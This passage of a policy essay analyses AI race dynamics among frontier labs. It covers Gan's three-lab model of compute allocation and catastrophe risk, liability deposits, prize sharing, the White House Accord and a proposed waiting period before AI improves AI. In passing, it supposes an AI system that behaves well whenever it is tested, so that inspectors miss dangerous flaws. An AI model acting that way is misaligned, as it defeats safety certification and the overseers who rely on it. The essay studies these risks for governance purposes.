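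Outside estimates do not yet show how much developers spend on safety. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how the group estimates the compute that five large developers use for research and development and for running models, but it has no separate category for safety work. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every job its chips run, have auditors check the records, and publish totals by type of use. They think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat, which would be accurate enough to detect a large shift away from capability research. But if that error is in percentage points of compute, it would be as large as Anthropic's whole safety share, so the audit might be too imprecise to measure safety spending.

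Anthropic provides some evidence that competition affects how it divides its compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company would expect its numbers to change if developers coordinated on a slower pace. It does not say which way the safety share would move, and a company has an interest in blaming its rivals for its choices. But the remark is what one would expect if safety work slows development.

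Anthropic also seems to plan its safety measures according to how much they would slow it down. It intends to let outside evaluators work inside the company whether or not its competitors do the same. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the documents for its stock-market listing to mean that it will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. A developer that hosts evaluators has to spend some money and give up a little secrecy, whereas one that slows down alone could lose the race.

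## How liability, prize sharing and common rules would change the safety level

A developer that slows down alone may lose the race, but a rule that slows every developer equally doesn't change any developer's chance of winning. In a model published in November 2026, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates how much safer such a rule would make AI development.

### Three labs and a common rule

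Gan models what he calls the takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate the engineering behind machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each decide how much of their compute to put into capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest serves customers. Each lab's compute doubles every six months.

In the model, using a capable system carries some danger every month, and so does each step up in capability. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces both dangers. A year of safety research removes almost two-thirds of the danger at every later level of capability. A lab that goes slowly is exposed to each system for longer, but it knows more about safety by the time it builds the most dangerous ones. With Gan's numbers, the extra knowledge usually outweighs the longer exposure.

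A catastrophe at any of the three labs wipes out the value of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a prize equal to half their combined value. A lab one year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

The table compares outcomes when the labs race with outcomes when the terms change. The common rule sets the pace that would be best for the labs as a group. The takeoff times for the last two rows follow from Gan's formula.

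| Case | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each lab counts all the harm its own research adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| 25% safety share for every lab, speed left free | 75% | 16 months | 54% |

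When every lab has to spend 25% of its compute on safety, the labs speed up and have no compute left for customers, and the risk falls by only about 21 percentage points. Adding a common rule on speed would bring the risk down to 4.1%. The labs would also speed up if safety research became 25% more productive, so the risk would fall from 75% to 66%, rather than to the 63% it would reach if they kept their pace.

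The common rule would nearly halt capability research, giving it almost no compute for nearly six years. AI would still advance because the labs' total compute would grow almost 3,000-fold, but it is hard to see who would pay for that growth if models barely improved. The version with at most a year's delay is easier to imagine, but it leaves a 47% risk.

### Why the labs race so fast

A lab in the model accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers the total hazard by more than a certain amount, which Gan calls a hurdle. Under a common rule, a month's delay costs the labs only the interest on their future profits, r, which is 0.25% a month. For a lab in a race, the hurdle is

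N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs, π is the prize's share of their total value, and κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds against a rival. With three labs, a π of one half and a κ of 7.5%, the hurdle is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, which is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

The racing labs go too fast because they compete for the prize and because each ignores the two-thirds of the added danger that falls on the other labs. If speed stopped affecting who wins, the risk would fall from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each lab first had to count all the harm from its own research, the risk would fall to 33%, and removing the contest would then close only another 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap. The order matters because a lab that counts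 only a third of the harm will take the same risk for a third of the gain, so the contest adds more risk when labs ignore the harm they do to others.

All these results depend on assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan describes them as a scenario. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, and the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44%. Nobody has measured how much speed affects who wins, so Gan chose the value of κ that makes racing labs spend half their compute on capability research. The contest's large role in the results therefore follows partly from that choice.

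For some inputs, no value of κ gives that result. If the full-speed takeoff takes less than about 13 months, delay reduces the danger too little, and a lab whose rivals spend half their compute on research does better by going at full speed or close to its slowest speed than by matching them. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, the labs would spend more than half their compute on research even without a contest. In surveys that Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5 to 10%, though these estimates aren't conditional on a full-speed takeoff.

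### Restraint by one lab, and publishing everything

If one lab alone adopts the common rule's pace, its two rivals slow down only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, which is about a quarter of the improvement if all three followed the rule. By Gan's formula, the careful lab's chance of winning the prize would drop from a third to about 1%.

In their model of divided budgets, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find that when one firm can convincingly commit to more safety, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off, according to UChicago Harris. In Gan's model, a small amount of restraint by one lab leads its rivals to slow down only if the prize is large compared with the rest of a lab's value. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

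A common rule needs enforcement because a lab could expect to gain by secretly breaking it, even with the added risk of catastrophe. If one of the three labs went back to full speed while the other two kept following the rule, the risk of catastrophe would rise from 6% to about 39%. If no catastrophe happened, the cheater would win the prize about 96% of the time.

Requiring every lab to publish its capability findings immediately would remove this temptation. The labs would advance together and each would bear the full danger its research added, so in Gan's model they would choose the same pace as under the common rule, even without a speed limit. Publication would work less well in practice, because a lab that published late would keep a lead for a while, some research would stay private, and foreign rivals could read the findings too. These findings are also a lab's most valuable secrets,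 so it would probably publish them only if a law forced it and its competitors to.

### Making the developer pay

A disaster does not deter the countries in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, because it costs each of them the same whichever one causes it. Liability changes that by adding a penalty, F, that only the developer of the unsafe system pays. In the terms used earlier, where s is the chance that the system is safe, a firm prefers deploying to letting its rival deploy only if

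s(W + L) − c > (1 − s)F

David Tan calculates how large the penalty F must be for a firm to wait until the prize justifies the risk to both players. When the loser of the race loses nothing (L = 0), F must be 2D, twice what the disaster costs each player. With an 80% chance of safety, a cost of $200 billion and a D of $10,000 billion, that is $20,000 billion. A firm would then deploy only once the prize was above $5,250 billion, rather than $250 billion without the penalty. If coming second costs $1,000 billion, as in the earlier examples, the penalty must be about $28,000 billion, because the firm has more reason to go first and winning does more harm to its rival. The penalty would also have to be larger with more players, since a disaster would hurt all of them.

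No company could pay such a sum, and after a catastrophe there might be no court to order payment. Tan therefore proposes that developers put up money before they deploy, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. A developer that deployed without an independent safety certificate would lose the money even if nothing went wrong.

Tan accepts that a deposit of 2D is impossible when D is the cost of global ruin, but smaller deposits still help. In the example with no loss from coming second, a penalty of $1,000 billion would raise the prize at which a firm deploys from $250 billion to $500 billion. He expects deposits to work best for severe disasters that people would survive, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. He also argues that deposits would make extinction less likely, since the same flaws in an AI system could cause either kind of disaster.

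That argument depends on the certificate being reliable. An inspector would have to recognise a flaw that could cause extinction, perhaps in a system that behaves well whenever someone tests it. A developer that expected winning to bring total dominance might also choose to give up its deposit.

### Sharing the prize

A windfall clause is a promise to share the profits if they turn out to be enormous. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the idea in 2020, and Tan uses it to weaken the incentive to be first. In his model, the smallest share of the prize that the second player must receive is

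S* = (1 − s)D / [c + 2(1 − s)D]

With the same numbers, that is 48%. If D were only $1,000 billion, it would be 33%. At 50%, neither player gains by being first, so the race ends however bad the disaster would be. But each player would then prefer that the other pay for the project, which could also delay useful AI.

A smaller share can also stop a firm that thinks transformative AI is unlikely from building it. In the two-firm investment example, both firms built at odds of 15%, and each expected to lose $125 billion. If the winner must pay the loser $750 billion, the gap between winning and losing falls from $3,000 billion to $1,500 billion. The odds a firm needs to break even when its rival also builds then rise from 13.3% to 26.7%, and even a firm building alone needs odds of 16%. At 15%, therefore, neither firm builds, and both are better off.

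In Gan's model, reducing the prize from 50% to 25% of the labs' total value cuts the compute for capability research to about 8% and the risk to 49%. This is nearly as good as a common rule with a year's delay, and nobody has to monitor how fast the labs work. But someone would have to make the winner pay. A court could probably force a company with an unusually profitable product to do so, but not one whose AI had given it more power than the government.

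### Fewer labs, dearer compute or a public developer

If two of Gan's three labs merged, the remaining two would put 11% of their compute into capability research, and the risk would fall to 53%, the same reduction as with the 25% safety share. A fourth lab would raise the risk to 81%. However, a merger would also give the remaining labs more power over prices, which the model leaves out.

Limits on chips or other resources can backfire when there are few labs, as the previous section explained. Dziuda would therefore limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. She and her co-authors also see merit in a government-sponsored project that puts safety before speed. It could reach AGI more safely, and private firms would become more cautious in response, because a firm has less reason to rush if the rival that might beat it is careful. But the project would have to stay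 careful when it fell behind, and a government that feared another country's AI might not allow that.

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, the earlier study of compute prices, Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager find that a tax on compute makes AI more dangerous if extra spending improves safety faster than it improves performance. Subsidies in their model can also backfire unless they are very large. A subsidy to a developer only slightly more worried about safety than its rivals often makes things worse.

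### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Each company promised to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that its controls work, bring in an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee the results. The companies also agreed to work to stop their AI tools from breaking into computer systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

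The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speed. At best, audits could lead labs to do more safety work. Gan's 25% safety share gives a rough idea of how much that might achieve, but the figure is generous, since Anthropic's safety work took about 6% of its research compute in July.

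But Gan's model does not measure how well audits work, and the accord could make stronger measures possible. The auditors could develop the skills to certify that a system is safe, which Tan's deposits require. The accord also says it may make sense to turn its steps into law, which would make the audits binding but leave the companies free to race.

Companies that also agreed to limit how fast they develop AI could face challenges under competition law. Gan cites the law firm Crowell & Moring, which warns that even the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. He would treat standards for safety and pace differently from agreements on prices or output, but he does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.

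### A waiting period before AI improves AI

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would limit the speed of AI development. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block dangerous models. Labs would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger new model to improve later ones. Amodei wants to prevent AI from building its own successors without human understanding or control. He opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day version of the wait.

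Outside researchers expect the longer wait to delay advanced AI by only a few months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's takeoff model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because a lab can keep doing research with its previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

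If every lab in Gan's model halved its capability research, takeoff would take about four months longer and the risk would fall from 75% to 66%. The waiting period works differently, so this is only a rough guide to the effect of a similar delay. It suggests that the proposal would help but leave most of the risk in place.

Critics who want a slower race call the plan too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks 14 days is hopelessly short. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, supports much of the plan but thinks getting to very low risk would take many years of slower development. He doubts the United States can slow down for that long without an agreement between the two countries, because its lead over China is much shorter. He would also prefer to cap the compute that labs use for AI research.

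A waiting period needs a clear starting date that a lab can't fake. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the lab send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of each version of a model. The lab could then use that version only for safety tests until a set number of days had passed. A lab that wrongly claimed a model was too weak to fall under the rule would face a penalty, and the auditor could allow early use in an emergency. Training could continue during the wait, since pausing it would give labs a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. The auditor would still need a way to catch a lab that used a model without reporting it.

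Other critics suspect that the plan serves Anthropic. In *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026), the Patriot Post asks who would benefit most from the rules. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes regulation to suit itself. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

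The suspicion is reasonable for assessments and audits, which take up a larger share of a small lab's budget than a big one's and so could keep newcomers out. It applies less to the waiting period, which covers only much stronger frontier models and so mainly affects the leaders. A rule can also benefit both the company that proposes it and the public. Bueno de Mesquita points out that firms may support common rules out of self-interest, because such rules relieve them of the pressure to cut safety. In Gan's model, a rule that kept out a fourth lab would make AI safer, even if customers paid more for it.

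### What works on a firm with low odds

The players in Gan's and Tan's models already expect powerful AI to arrive. A firm that doubts it will respond differently to the same measures. In the previous section's example, one of five equal firms spent $9 billion on safety when it put the odds of powerful AI at 10%. The following calculation extends that example and does not come from any of these papers. At the same odds, any one of three measures would raise the firm's spending to $16 billion: a $4,000 billion penalty for causing a disaster, if the firm could pay it; prize sharing that halves what the firm loses by being slower; or a subsidy that covers half the cost of safety work. The firm never spends more than $64 billion, because that amount eliminates the 40% chance that its own system would cause a disaster.

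| Odds of transformative AI | No measure | Penalty | Prize sharing | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 44 | 64 | 30 |
| 10% | 9 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 1% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Prize sharing works best on a firm that thinks transformative AI is fairly likely, because it reduces what the firm loses by slowing down, and that loss matters only if the technology arrives. It adds almost nothing to the safety budget of a firm that puts the odds at 1%, though it may persuade that firm not to build at all. The subsidy works best on a sceptical firm, which mainly objects to paying for safety work that may never be needed. The penalty multiplies safety spending by about 1.8 whatever odds the firm assigns, so a sceptical firm still spends very little.

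A legal minimum for safety spending applies whatever the firm believes. But the firm pays for it now, so a firm that doubts transformative AI will arrive has the most reason to oppose it. A rule that takes effect only when AI reaches an agreed level of ability should meet less resistance. If the rule would then cost a firm $500 billion, the expected cost is $50 billion for a firm that sees a 10% chance of AI reaching that level, and $5 billion for one that sees a 1% chance. Prize sharing among equal firms costs nothing on average, since each is as likely to receive money as to pay it.

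If a rule applies only once transformative AI arrives, low odds of arrival shrink its expected costs and benefits in the same proportion. So a sceptic and a believer who agree about what would happen after arrival should also agree on whether the rule is worth having. A firm that calls transformative AI very unlikely but fights the rule hard may think it more likely than it admits. It may also fear that regulators will apply the rule to ordinary AI products, which is a good reason to define precisely what triggers it.

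The rule has to become binding while firms are still unsure whether anyone will win. At that stage, a firm expects to give up little by promising to slow down or share the prize. Once it is about to win, keeping the promise could cost it hundreds of billions of dollars, so it will have a strong reason to look for a way out.
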